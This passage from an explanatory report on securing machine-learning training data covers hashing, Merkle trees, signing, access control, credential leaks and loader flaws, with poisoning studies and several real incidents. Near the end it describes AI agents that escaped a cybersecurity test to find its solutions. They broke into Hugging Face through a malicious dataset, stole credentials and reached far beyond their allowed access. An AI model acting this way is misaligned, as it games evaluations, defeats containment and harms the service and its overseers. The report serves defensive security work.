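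Git's identifiers normally use SHA-1, which is vulnerable to collision attacks, although Git rejects files that show signs of the known ones. Pinning a dataset to a Git identifier also relies on the hub to return the right files. A team can cover both weaknesses by comparing its downloads with SHA-256 hashes it saved earlier. Hashes can't restore deleted data, so the team also needs a second copy under someone else's control.

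The amount of storage a new version needs depends heavily on how the team divides its data into files. Suppose the team corrects one label in Supplier 3's records. DVC will store another 50,000 records, or 2.5% of the dataset, if each supplier's records are in a separate file, but it will store the whole dataset again if all 2,000,000 records are in one file. lakeFS (2025) announced in November 2025 that it had acquired the DVC project, so the two tools may become less distinct.

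### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree gives a whole dataset a single fingerprint and also makes it possible to check one record at a time. The team first computes a hash for each record, called a leaf:

ℓᵢ = *H*(idᵢ ‖ *y*ᵢ ‖ *h*ᵢ).

Here *H* is SHA-256, idᵢ is the record's number, *y*ᵢ is its label, *h*ᵢ is a hash of its contents, and ‖ means joining the pieces end to end. The team then joins the leaves in pairs and hashes each pair:

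parent = *H*(left ‖ right).

It repeats this with the results until one hash, the root, remains. Suppose a dataset has four records and someone changes the label of record 3 from "complaint" to "enquiry".

| Level | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | ℓ₁, ℓ₂, ℓ₃, ℓ₄ | ℓ₁, ℓ₂, **ℓ₃′**, ℓ₄ |
| Pairs | *a* = *H*(ℓ₁ ‖ ℓ₂), *b* = *H*(ℓ₃ ‖ ℓ₄) | *a*, **_b_′** = *H*(ℓ₃′ ‖ ℓ₄) |
| Root | *r* = *H*(*a* ‖ *b*) | **_r_′** = *H*(*a* ‖ *b*′) |

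The new label changes the leaf, the leaf changes its parent, and the parent changes the root. The other half of the tree stays the same.

To prove that record 3 belongs to the original dataset, the team supplies the record with ℓ₄ and *a*. The person checking it computes ℓ₃, combines it with ℓ₄ to get *b*, combines *a* with *b*, and compares the result with *r*. A proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, which is log₂ *N*, rounded up, for *N* records. The example's 2,000,000 records fall between 2²⁰ and 2²¹, so each proof needs 21 hashes, or 672 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

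A supplier could use such a proof to confirm that the team had not altered one of its records, without seeing anyone else's data. With a single hash of the whole dataset, the supplier would need all 2,000,000 records. If two versions have different roots, the team can also find the altered record by following the mismatched hashes down the tree's 21 levels.

Everyone who builds the tree has to put the records in the same order and mark clearly where each field ends. Without these marks, record 12 with label 3 and record 1 with label 23 would both begin "123", and they would have the same leaf if their contents were identical.

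### Signing and publishing the root

The team signs the root together with the dataset's name, version number and date. Without the version number, an attacker could replace the corrected dataset with an older, poisoned version, and the signature check would pass because the old signature is still valid.

A signature does not protect against someone who has the signing key. A dishonest administrator could change some labels, rebuild the tree, sign the new root with an old date and delete the original. Limiting who may sign reduces this risk, and publishing each root in an append-only log makes the deception detectable.

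The log can itself be a Merkle tree whose leaves include the published dataset roots. Whenever the log grows, its operator publishes a new log root and can prove that the new log contains all the old entries in the same order. Suppose the team logs the root of training set version 3 in June, and the administrator presents a different root for version 3 in September. Anyone can find the mismatch by comparing the September root with the June entry. Removing the June entry would change the log's root, which would no longer match the copies that outsiders had saved.

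This works only if outsiders save and compare those copies. For example, a Git repository can serve as a log, but an administrator can replace its history on the server, and only someone with an earlier copy would notice.

### Stopping a run with altered labels

*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) implements a Merkle check for a classifier that recognises vehicles by their sound. The data consisted of about 9,600 recordings from road junctions in Melbourne, of which about 84% were of cars and only 2.7% of trucks. The attacker could edit any unsigned file in the pipeline, and relabelled 48 recordings of trucks as cars. These were 0.5% of all the recordings but about a quarter of the trucks in the training set.

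Across three training runs, the poisoned model mistook an average of 95.7% of the test trucks for cars. Its overall accuracy was 87.6%, the same as the clean model's. Misclassifying every example of a class can lower overall accuracy by at most that class's share of the test data, so overall accuracy is a poor way to detect attacks on rare classes.

There are reasons to be cautious about the 95.7% figure. The classifier was already weak, since a program that always answered "car" would score about 84%. If the clean model had recognised most trucks, an attack that made it misclassify nearly all of them would have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 percentage points, but accuracy did not change. The clean model may already have been confusing trucks with other vehicles such as buses, but the paper does not report accuracy for individual classes. The largest attack also involved 192 truck labels,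 although the training set had only about 182 trucks.

In a second attack, Dahme also added a small white square to the spectrograms, the pictures of sound frequencies that the model learned from. The model misclassified trucks equally often with and without the square, so the false labels alone accounted for the errors.

Dahme's defence uses a hash tree in which each leaf combines a recording's identifier, its label, the hash of the sound file and the hash of the spectrogram. Every stage of the pipeline is meant to sign its output before the next stage uses it. The training program recomputes the root before loading any data, and it stopped with an error when given a poisoned label list. Dahme chose ML-DSA-65 for signatures, a method that should withstand future quantum computers, because an attacker could save signed records today and forge new ones once such computers exist. The paper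 gives no measurements of the time these checks add.

### Signing data that is already poisoned

Data can be poisoned even if it has a valid signature and an accurate provenance record. Dahme's list of possible attackers includes a compromised labelling contractor, and the Merkle check would not stop one. If the contractor changed the 48 labels before delivery, the tree would contain the false labels, the root would match and training would go ahead.

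The team can sign a short screening report along with the data so that later users do not mistake the signature for approval of the contents. The report should list the checks the team ran and the dataset version it checked.

Dahme concludes that cryptographic checks are the only reliable defence against both attacks. That seems too strong, because according to the paper's own comparison of defences, measuring accuracy separately for each class catches changed labels. This could also expose false labels from a contractor if the team has trustworthy labels for its test data, so a team needs it as well as cryptographic checks.

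### Labels, settings and templates

The signature protects only what the team includes under the root. Labels are often stored in a separate file, and an attacker who edits that file can change what the model learns without changing any inputs. The list that divides records into training and test sets also needs a hash, since moving a few records can hide a failure. So do the cleaning scripts and configuration files, because they determine which records the training program reads and how it converts them.

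Prompt templates are easy to overlook in dataset versioning. When developers fine-tune a language model, a template usually adds instructions and formatting around every example. Changing one line of the template can therefore change every example the model is trained on without changing the hash of any stored record.

In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) changed models' answers after training without altering the models themselves. They edited only a settings file and a wrapper, the script that builds the prompt and formats the answer. The wrapper altered the answers only when both files contained the right hidden values, so inspecting either file alone was less likely to reveal the attack. The attack, which usually produced a harmless banner, succeeded in 91% to 100% of cases across five recent models.

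When the publisher signed the model weights and software packages but not these two files, the attack still succeeded in 75% to 82% of cases. The signatures probably had little to do with the decrease, because they didn't cover the files responsible for the attack. Arif and colleagues argue that signing the complete bundle would block the attack by design. That holds if the user accepts only the original publisher's signature. Otherwise, a malicious developer could sign a complete bundle too.

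### Proving which data trained a model

With VAMP's signed manifests, a builder could still train on extra data without declaring it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) rules this out with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone verify that a calculation followed certain rules without seeing the private data used in it.

1. Before training, the builder publishes the Merkle root of the dataset, a hash of the starting model and a hash of the training settings.
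2. For each training step, the builder selects a batch of examples and proves that they all belong to the dataset. A public random seed can make the selection repeatable, or the builder can keep it secret.
3. The builder proves that the change to the model follows from that batch and the declared settings.
4. Software combines the proofs for all the steps into one.
5. Anyone can check the final proof against the published hashes and the finished model.

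If the builder adds an outside record or skips a step, the proof should fail. In tests, Akgül and colleagues altered the learning rate and another setting, and the proof failed each time. The method can also enforce limits on the mixture, such as a maximum of 5% medical examples, without revealing which examples the builder used.

Producing the proof takes far more computation than checking it. A laptop verified the final 4.1-megabyte proof in about 181 milliseconds. Each training step took 16.8 seconds to prove in the smaller of the two main configurations and 31.2 seconds in the larger, with peak memory of about 24 and 38 gigabytes. Doubling the length of the examples raised the smaller configuration's time to 40 seconds. The method also replaces some exact calculations with approximations, which raised the model's perplexity by 2% to 3%.

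These tests used batches of 64 examples. At that size, one pass through 2,000,000 examples would take 31,250 steps, and proving those steps one after another at 16.8 seconds each would take about six days.

The costs apply only to LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original model unchanged. Proofs for full fine-tuning are still expensive, according to the paper, which does not name the model used or give its size, so it is hard to estimate the cost for a particular project. For now, the method looks most suitable for a company that fine-tunes a model on private data and must satisfy an outside auditor.

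### Versioning in practice

The best figures on everyday versioning cover models rather than datasets. In *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024) examined 52,227 language models, using data from March 2024. Only 3,471 (6.6%) had a version number in their name. They also counted 524,419 changes to model weight files in the same repositories' histories.

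The contrast is somewhat exaggerated because the first number counts models and the second counts file changes, many of which may be routine saves during a single upload or training run. Hugging Face also gives every change a commit identifier, so users could still have pinned any version that remained in the history. But they lacked a clear sign that the model had changed and an explanation of how.

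Version numbers were not very informative even where they existed. Models with a new major version, such as v2, had an average of 31 types of change, compared with 10 for those with a minor version, such as v1.1. But when Ajibode and colleagues grouped the changes into nine categories, they found no statistically significant difference between major and minor versions. They suggest that developers often choose the numbers arbitrarily.

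There is less evidence on datasets than on models. A 2024 study by Toma and Bezemer, cited by Ajibode and colleagues, found that most datasets and models in machine-learning applications were stored in ordinary file systems without proper version control. This suggests that many datasets have no commit identifier to pin, but it is not a count of undeclared changes like the one for models.

Some dataset publishers do more. *Hypergraphx-data* (2026), a repository of network data, gives each version a SHA-256 hash and a three-part number. The first part changes when an update may affect research results, the second when the publisher adds descriptive information, and the third after small corrections, such as fixes to the attributes of individual items. This numbering is useful to researchers, but a small change can still be dangerous. Under a similar scheme, an attacker could present the 48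 false labels in Dahme's experiment as a small correction, so a team should check the signature and screen the changed records however minor an update appears.

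## Controlling who can read and change data

Hashes and signatures expose a change to a dataset after someone has made it. Access control can prevent the change by limiting who can write to the dataset and who can use the signing key. It also limits who can read the data, and therefore who can steal it.

### Dividing up the rights

The hypothetical team could divide access rights by letting suppliers deliver files to an intake folder, having engineers prepare corrections in a working copy, and keeping approved versions in a separate store.

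| Role | Read | Add | Change | Delete | Approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Own deliveries | New files in own intake folder | No | No | No |
| Annotators | Records on their own list | Labels for those records | Own labels, until they submit them | No | No |
| Engineers | Cleaned dataset | Proposed corrections | Own working copy | Own working copy | No |
| Automated jobs | Cleaning job: intake folders. Training job: approved versions | Cleaning job: cleaned files. Training job: models | No | No | No |
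| Release approvers | Cleaned dataset, list of changes, access logs | No | No | No | New versions, two people at a time |

The table follows the principle of least privilege, giving each person or program only the rights its task requires. A thief with Supplier 17's password could poison that supplier's 2.5% of the data but could not touch the other 39 suppliers' files. A malicious software package inside the training job could ruin the current model but could not alter the dataset for later runs. Least privilege does not prevent attacks that stay within someone's proper rights. Supplier 17 slipped in the 250 poisoned records using only the permission it needed to deliver data.

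The table also separates duties so that nobody can complete a sensitive task alone. Engineers can prepare a new version but cannot release it, and approvers can release it but cannot edit it. This stops an engineer from changing labels and then signing the result, although an engineer and the approvers could still collude. A team of three may also be too small to keep the roles apart.

The table leaves out the storage administrator. Someone has to hold this role, and that person can usually grant themselves any access right. The team can reduce the risk by keeping these powers in a separate account that nobody uses for daily work.

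Read access needs limits too. In January 2026, a US jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of trade secrets about the company's AI technology, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The engineer copied information and was not accused of altering any, so controls on changing data would not have prevented the theft. Narrower read access limits how much one person can take, but an employee who needs the data for work can still copy it.

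### Two-person approval

Under two-person approval, a change enters the dataset only after someone other than its author has examined and accepted it. Suppose 20 people can change the team's dataset, and each has a 1% chance per year of turning dishonest or losing their login to an attacker. If each of them can act alone, the chance of at least one compromised person in a year is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

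If every change needs two people, the attacker needs two compromised people, and the chance falls to

1 − 0.99²⁰ − (20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹) ≈ 1.7%.

The inputs are invented, and the second result generously assumes that the compromises are independent and that an honest reviewer catches every malicious change. The compromises would not be independent if the same malware infected everyone's laptop. If honest reviewers catch only half of the malicious changes, the chance of a successful attack is about 10%, so most of the benefit depends on careful reviewing.

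Two-person approval is a fairly good defence against tampering but a poor one against a supplier whose bad records look ordinary. A reviewer who saw a list of 48 trucks relabelled as cars, as in Dahme's experiment, would have good reason to ask questions. A program should generate that list by comparing the old and new versions of the dataset, because a dishonest author could leave entries out. A first delivery of 50,000 records is much harder to review because there is no earlier version to compare it with.

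### Credentials that expire

A credential is a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of permission. Anyone who steals one gets all its rights for as long as it works, so credentials should have narrow rights and expire quickly.

In July 2020, Microsoft's AI researchers posted instructions on GitHub for downloading image-recognition models from the company's cloud storage. The download link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, a code that gives access to anyone who has the link. Wiz, the security company that discovered the problem, describes it in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*. The token opened the entire storage account instead of just the models, which exposed 38 terabytes of private data. This included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, secret keys and over 30,000 internal messages. Anyone with the link could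 also overwrite or delete files.

The token was set to expire in October 2021, but the day after that date, a new entry on GitHub extended it to October 2051. An expiry date gives little protection if a credential can be renewed for 30 years as easily as for a week.

Wiz points out that an attacker could have put malicious code into the models, which were in a file format that can run code when opened. Neither Wiz nor Microsoft reports that anyone did so, but neither company describes access logs that would rule out tampering over nearly three years. Wiz notes that customers have to turn on such logging separately for each storage account. Microsoft (2023) concluded that the leak exposed no customer data.

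Microsoft disabled the token two days after Wiz reported it. The company's own scanner had already found the link, but the finding was wrongly marked as a false positive. Microsoft fixed the cause of that error and expanded GitHub's checks of public code to detect any SAS token that grants excessive rights or lasts too long.

Microsoft also recommends that such links last an hour or less. This suits a program that can request a new link whenever it needs one, but it would not work for a link in public instructions. Wiz's advice to put public files in their own storage account fits this case better, because a badly configured token would then expose only files that were already public. Wiz also warns that administrators cannot list the tokens of this type their staff have created. To cancel one, they have to change the account's main key, which cancels all the others signed with it.

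Many developers leak credentials by writing them directly into their code. In November 2023, a researcher at Lasso Security searched GitHub and Hugging Face for Hugging Face access tokens and found 1,681 that still worked (Lanyado, 2023, *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*). These gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations. Tokens belonging to 655 users had write permission, and 77 of these could write to an organisation's repositories, including those behind the Llama 2 and Pythia models.

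The tokens also gave write access to 14 datasets, each with tens or hundreds of thousands of downloads a month. Anyone with such a token could have poisoned a popular dataset under its real publisher's name, and comparing account names would not have exposed the tampering. Lanyado's team confirmed the access by creating a model repository called "test" in Meta's account. The team reported no changes to any dataset.

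Many of the owners, including Meta, Google and Microsoft, revoked their tokens the day they heard. Hugging Face fixed a related flaw that let an officially retired type of token download private models. Lanyado also urged the site to scan continually for exposed tokens, as GitHub already did for its own tokens.

Short-lived credentials would have made most old tokens in public code useless. They help much less against a thief who acts at once, since a credential that lasts an hour gives enough time to upload 250 records.

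### Write-once storage

Write-once storage prevents ordinary users from changing or deleting a file for a fixed period. This stops an intruder from replacing or destroying an approved dataset version. Someone could still add a bad new version, and the storage preserves poisoned files as well as clean ones. Some products let a senior administrator lift the lock early.

*北京首例破坏人工智能模型刑事案件终审 工程师犯破坏计算机信息系统罪被判刑* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes Beijing's first criminal case over the destruction of AI models, which shows what can happen when old logins keep working. In July and August 2024, a technology company told one department three times to move its files to a new group of servers, and said that staff would then lose access to the old ones. But an engineer's old login still worked in September, and the engineer used it to open another team's folder and enter a command that deletes everything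 without confirmation.

The command ran for more than 17 hours before operations staff noticed and stopped it. It deleted 89 terabytes, including several of the company's models and their training data. The other team halted all development and spent nearly 20 days recovering most of the files.

The engineer claimed to have thought the old servers were abandoned. Prosecutors argued that the engineer had been secretly using the company's computers for outside work and wanted to free up space. A court sentenced the engineer to five years and ten months in prison and ordered compensation of about 204,000 yuan. An appeal failed in June 2026.

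Intent mattered a great deal in court, but the same controls would have prevented an accident or an attack. The company announced that access would end but did not revoke it, and the login could delete another team's files. Write-once storage would have protected finished datasets and saved models, though not the working files that the team changed every day. Prosecutors later advised the company to tighten its access management, secure its backups and prepare an emergency response plan.

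Permanent storage can conflict with a duty to delete personal data. Agencies from the US, Britain, Australia and New Zealand jointly recommend an append-only, signed database where feasible but accept that users may need to delete older material (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025). A team can handle this by setting a limited retention period and requiring two people to approve any earlier deletion.

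### Access logs and the ByteDance case

An access log records who opened or changed a file, and when. It can identify a culprit and may deter others, but it doesn't block anything. An attacker whose actions resemble normal work may still go unnoticed, and one who can edit the log can remove the evidence. The log should therefore be stored on a system that the people it covers cannot change.

Login records played a part in an accusation of sabotage at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which dismissed an intern in August 2024 for interfering with a research team's model training. In a public statement reported that October in Yicai's *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*, the company said the incident had not harmed the project or the company's business. Marketing-Interactive's *ByteDance sues former intern for US$1.1m over code attack on model training*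 describes a notice to staff in which ByteDance dated the attacks to June and July 2024 and blamed them on the intern's anger over how the team shared its resources.

The intern and the former colleagues disagree about almost everything else. Yang (2026), in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒*, summarises an October 2026 podcast in which the intern admitted stopping another intern's jobs about five times over some ten days but denied poisoning anything. The colleagues allege nearly five months of sabotage against at least two projects. In their English report, *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, they also accuse the intern of modifying saved models.

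The allegation most relevant to datasets concerns LlamaGen, an image generator. According to Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026), which relies mainly on the colleagues' account, the project kept its captions, already converted into numbers, on the group's shared storage. From March 2024, someone allegedly altered these numbers so that they no longer matched the pictures, while keeping their overall statistics normal. The monitoring software raised no alarm, and the project's lead researcher spent weeks looking for a fault in the settings and storage.

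Training recovered when the researcher fetched fresh files from outside the shared storage and locked their permissions. Of these cases, this one comes closest to showing an access control stopping an attack, but the evidence is weak because the researcher took both steps at once and either might have been enough.

The colleagues say the sabotage then moved to a larger video project and continued until 30 July, when an engineer found altered software on one machine. Login records reportedly showed that only the intern had accessed that machine without authorisation around the time of the faults. The colleagues also say the attacker's scripts restored the original modification dates of altered files. If so, those dates would have misled anyone who relied on them, which is a good reason to keep a separate log.

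ifeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) checked three people who had put their names to the colleagues' document and found that two were joint first authors on the video project. This makes it more likely that the document is genuine, but they are also parties to the dispute. ByteDance sued for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), as Insurance Journal (2024) reported. The first court treated the matter as a breach of contract and awarded 500,000 yuan plus the intern's wages, according to Yang. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was undecided in October 2026.

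An industry insider told Yicai that the missing control was permission isolation, which limits each person's rights to their own work. Going by the colleagues' account, this would have protected the shared captions. ByteDance responded by informing its staff, the intern's university and other companies, but these reports do not describe any change to its storage permissions.

### Encryption and secure enclaves

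Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. The joint guidance recommends it for data in storage, in transit and during processing. Encryption keeps data secret if someone steals a disk or intercepts a transfer, and some forms also reveal whether anyone without the key has altered the data.

Encryption cannot stop an authorised writer from poisoning the data. If *E* encrypts a record and *D* decrypts it, then *D*(*E*(*x*)) = *x* for every record *x*, including a poisoned one. Supplier 17's 250 records would be protected in transit, and the team would decrypt them to exactly what the supplier wrote.

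The guidance also recommends secure enclaves, its term for protected environments like the one Atlas uses to isolate training from the rest of the machine. The approved program inside will still train on whatever records it receives, so an enclave, like encryption, does not protect against a dishonest supplier.

### Evidence that access controls work

These incidents show which controls were missing, but not how much each control reduces the risk. Measuring that would require comparing similar organisations with and without the control, and counting failed attacks as well as successful ones. Public reports mostly cover incidents in which a control was missing or broken, and would be unlikely to mention an annotator who tried to open someone else's records and was refused access.

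Trend Micro investigated another over-permissive Microsoft storage link, this time in ordinary software distribution. The mistake is evidently not limited to AI researchers, so remedies from ordinary software security should apply here too. But this support is indirect, because the case shows a missing control and does not measure the benefit of having one.

The argument for access control is based more on how it works than on statistics. If a system enforces its rules correctly, a login without permission to write to a file cannot be used to change that file. This is a strong reason to remove rights that nobody needs, which usually takes little effort. It is weaker support for two-person approval, because the value of that approval depends on how well people review changes.

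### Costs to research and open datasets

Restrictions slow people down, and AI researchers share unusually large amounts of data. Wiz's co-founder Ami Luttwak told The Record that cases like Microsoft's are increasingly hard to monitor and avoid, because many teams have to move huge amounts of data and collaborate on public projects. Logging also costs money, and Wiz notes that the cost rises with the number of requests. The insider cited by Yicai adds that real-time monitoring takes considerable investment and coordination between departments.

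Overly strict rules can also weaken security. An engineer who waits three days for permission to read a file may borrow a colleague's password or keep a private copy, and then the access log will no longer show accurately who has read the data.

The hypothetical team can save much of this time by applying the strict rules only to releases. Engineers can change their own working copies without approval. Two people need to approve a version only when the team wants to use it to train a model for release. If that happens once a month and each approver spends half a day on it, approval takes one working day of staff time a month. The main danger is that someone in a hurry will train the final model on a working copy, so the training job should be able to read only approved versions.

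Restricting who can edit is harder for open datasets. Wikipedia depends on edits from strangers, and allowing only approved staff to change articles would also keep out most of the people who remove vandalism. A community project can instead let anyone propose or make edits but restrict who can publish a snapshot for training. The one-day delay that Carlini and colleagues proposed for Wikipedia works this way.

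Two-person approval is weaker when contributors are anonymous, because one attacker can open two accounts and approve their own change. A project can reserve approval for contributors with a long record of good work, which makes the attack take more time and effort, though a patient attacker could still build such a record.

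## Finding and fixing weaknesses in data-handling software

A program that opens a dataset has its own access rights, and an attacker may be able to misuse them by supplying a malicious file. For example, the invented team's cleaning job can read all 40 intake folders. If one supplier's file can make that job run commands, the supplier can read the other 39 folders without stealing a password.

### How opening a dataset can run code or expose files

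Some datasets come with a loading script, a short program that downloads the data and arranges it into rows. Loading the dataset runs this script with all of the user's permissions. Libraries usually require the user's consent first, but this safeguard can have flaws. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reported three such flaws in Diffusers, a library for image-generating models. They let a malicious model repository run code on any machine that loaded it.

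Loading a file saved with pickle, Python's built-in method for saving objects, can run harmful code. The file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and those instructions can call other functions on the computer. Loading it can therefore delete files or contact an attacker's server before anyone has looked at a record. This is how pickle normally works, and Python's documentation includes a warning to load only trusted pickles. Formats that store only text and numbers are safer.

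The safety of even those formats depends on the program that reads them. Parquet, a common format for large tables, is meant to hold data rather than programs. But PyArrow, a Python library that reads Parquet, could pass part of a file to pickle, which let a malicious file run code. Its developers fixed the flaw in 2023. It is listed as CVE-2023-47248 in the public catalogue of software flaws, and affected versions 0.14.0 to 14.0.0.

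Configuration files can also give an attacker a way to run code. They list where a dataset's files are and how to arrange them, and some loaders treat the entries as templates, meaning text with expressions that the software evaluates and replaces with the results. An uploader who writes the configuration also writes these expressions, and some template software will run almost any code in them.

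A file can also expose secrets without running any code. HDF5, a popular scientific format for large numerical datasets, lets a file refer to data stored in other files. If an online service opens an uploaded HDF5 file that refers to a private file on the service's own disk, it may show the private file's contents to the uploader.

Programmers know that their automated build systems run other people's code, so they isolate those systems. cloudmagazin (2026) argues that data pipelines run outside code too, but that teams tend not to take the same precautions with them because they think of pipelines as mere data processing.

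### The vulnerability-management cycle

For data-handling software, the cycle has five steps.

1. List every program and library that opens, unpacks, converts or stores data files, with its version and the machines it runs on. Include the libraries that other libraries install.
2. Scan the list automatically for versions with known flaws, and repeat the scan as new flaws become public.
3. Rank the results by exposure (whether outsiders' files can reach the flawed software) and by whether attackers are already using the flaw.
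4. Install the fixed version. If there isn't one yet, switch off the affected feature or stop accepting the files that use it.
5. Verify the fix on the machines themselves, then update the list.

*Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) describes a fairly ordinary flaw, CVE-2026-80047, in Hugging Face's main library for running models. The notice comes from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws. Some model repositories include their own code for generating text, and Transformers is supposed to get the user's consent before fetching it. Versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 saved the code to disk before checking for consent. The check still prevented the code from running, so the flaw alone did not give an attacker control of the machine. But it let an attacker leave a hostile file on the disk, which another flaw or a carelessly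 written script might later run.

Suppose a team has version 5.8.1 on two machines: a server that labels records with a single model from the team's own storage, and a test machine on which engineers try out new models from the internet. The team should upgrade the test machine first, even though the server is more important, because only the test machine loads strangers' repositories. After upgrading, the team should check the version in the running program, since a server may keep using the old one until it is restarted. The team should also load a harmless test repository and confirm that the program writes no code to disk without consent.

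The risk from a flaw depends heavily on exposure. Suppose, using invented values, that a flaw gives an exposed machine a 1% chance of compromise each day and a machine that never opens outside files a 0.01% chance. By the formula used earlier for sampling records, the risk over 30 days is 26% for the exposed machine and 0.3% for the other. Leaving the second machine unpatched for 100 days is about as risky as leaving the first unpatched for one day. Published severity scores don't reflect this difference, because they describe a flaw in general and not the machines on which a particular team runs the software. For the other half of the ranking, the US cybersecurity agency CISA publishes a helpful list of flaws that attackers have used in real attacks.

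The cycle works well for flaws that someone has found, catalogued and fixed, but the best-documented attack through a dataset began with a different kind of weakness.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents used a malicious dataset to break into Hugging Face's internal systems. The agents had escaped from a cybersecurity test and were looking for its solutions.

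Hugging Face runs a service that opens uploaded datasets and returns their first rows to anyone who asks. The service uses workers, which are programs that take jobs from a queue. The loader on these workers followed whatever was in a dataset's configuration, and the agents exploited two weaknesses in it. The first was that HDF5 files can refer to other files. When a worker opened the agents' dataset, it read files on its own disk and returned their contents as if they were data. These files included the worker's source code and its environment variables, the settings that the operating system passes to a program, which in this case contained passwords and access tokens. The second weakness, in a configuration template, let the agents run their own code on the worker.

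The loader kept a list of permitted web addresses, which, according to the security software company Elastic, had stopped the agents' earlier attempts to make a worker contact an internal address. But the list didn't apply to files on the worker's own disk. The template flaw was also a failure to check input. Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* reports that the loader evaluated code in a field that should have held only a number.

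Hugging Face's first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described two ways of running code, one of them through a remote loading script. Its detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, listed an HDF5 file read instead of the loading script. The correction matters because a service that had only disabled loading scripts would still have been open to the file read.

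The investigators recovered 17,613 actions, which they grouped into about 6,280 clusters. The daily totals below come from *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the consultancy noze. Most of the events come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date | Actions recovered | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Agents set up a base on an outside server |
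| 10 July | 1,135 | An agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset |
| 11 July | 7,677 | The malicious dataset exposed local files; agents then ran code on workers and took full control of a production machine |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Agents reached more internal systems and copied private data |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Agents proposed a change to private source code; Hugging Face cut off their access |

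The total covers the whole campaign, in which most of the actions achieved nothing and the agents spent only about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems.

The agents ran code on 41 workers. From there they collected credentials for cloud accounts, private code and Hugging Face's internal network. Within 13 hours of first running code on a worker, they had administrator access to several clusters (groups of computers managed as one system). The company had made this easier by using one credential for several clusters and accidentally giving it full administrator rights.

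The damage to customers was small by comparison. According to the company's summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the agents accessed the contents of five customer datasets, all apparently related to the test they were trying to cheat on. The only customer records they read were technical data about search queries.

Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. This is the most important finding for anyone who trains on data from the site, because the agents had found credentials for 14 accounts that could write to it. Those accounts carried the same poisoning risk as the tokens that Lanyado found in 2023.

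Accounts of what happened to Hugging Face's own code differ. In noze's summary, the company's review found no unauthorised changes or branches. OpenAI's later report describes agents modifying a private repository and opening a draft change, which triggered an automated test run before the branch was deleted. Both accounts agree that no altered software reached users, and the published packages matched their expected hashes. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, rightly warns that such a finding doesn't prove the intruders had no write access.

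Hugging Face closed both weaknesses in the loader, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also tightened the rules on which programs may start on its clusters, and blocked workers' access to the cloud provider's metadata service, an internal address that issues credentials to machines. During the attack, which took place mostly over a weekend, the company's monitoring had connected the signs but had not marked the alert as urgent enough to page anyone. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a member of staff within minutes on any day.

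### A documented feature that exposed files

The HDF Group, which maintains HDF5, objects to calling the file read a vulnerability. Its *HDF5 and the Hugging Face incident* points out that references to outside files have been a documented feature since version 1.0.0. The library has no access rights of its own and reads whatever the program using it is allowed to read. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which someone without access to a file tricks a program that has access into fetching it.

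A patch scanner would not have caught this problem, because it compares installed versions with a catalogue of known flaws. The feature was working as designed, so there was no flawed version to list, and a fully updated worker would have passed the scan. The HDF Group's *HDF5 was the mechanism, not the vulnerability* notes that updating the library would not have changed what the worker could read or whose requests it answered. For the same reason, patch scanners miss the risks of pickle files and loading scripts.

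The HDF Group has an interest in defending its format, but its argument is sound. If a scientist opens such a file on a laptop, only the scientist sees the unexpected data. The file became dangerous at Hugging Face because the worker held secrets and returned its results to whoever uploaded the file. One could still argue that a library should refuse such references unless the user asks for them. The default was reasonable when scientists mostly opened their own files, but it is much less reasonable for a public website.

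The argument also covers only this feature. OpenAI's report describes an agent using a different HDF5 technique to make a worker return a small piece of neighbouring memory. Reading past the end of a block of memory is normally a programming error, which a patch can fix.

The HDF Group has since moved some way towards safer defaults. In a security audit dated 31 August 2026, Heber and Pourmal (2026) say that patching is necessary but will not by itself eliminate the classes of weakness they found. They propose security profiles that a program would select when it opens a file, so that hostile input is handled more strictly. They also want the library to finish decoding a file before it builds anything from the contents, and recommend more automated testing with deliberately malformed files. According to The HDF Group's *HDF5 beyond the file*, the audit has 14 formal findings, only one of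 them rated critical. That finding describes a service that lets a file's contents determine what is read from a worker's disk, much as Hugging Face's did.

If scanners can't find such features, people have to look for them. In the Chinese-language post *下載 dataset 的那一刻，你其實已經在執行第三方程式*, written shortly after the first disclosure, ryanvale (2026) suggests asking four questions about each step that handles a dataset: who supplied the code, which worker runs it, which files and credentials it can reach, and which network addresses it can contact. At Hugging Face, the answers would have shown that strangers could supply code and file paths to a worker that held production credentials.

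A team can also test for the problem directly by placing a dummy file on the worker, submitting a dataset that refers to it, and checking that the loader rejects the reference. The test should stay after the fix, because a later update may turn the feature back on.

### Isolating the workers that open files

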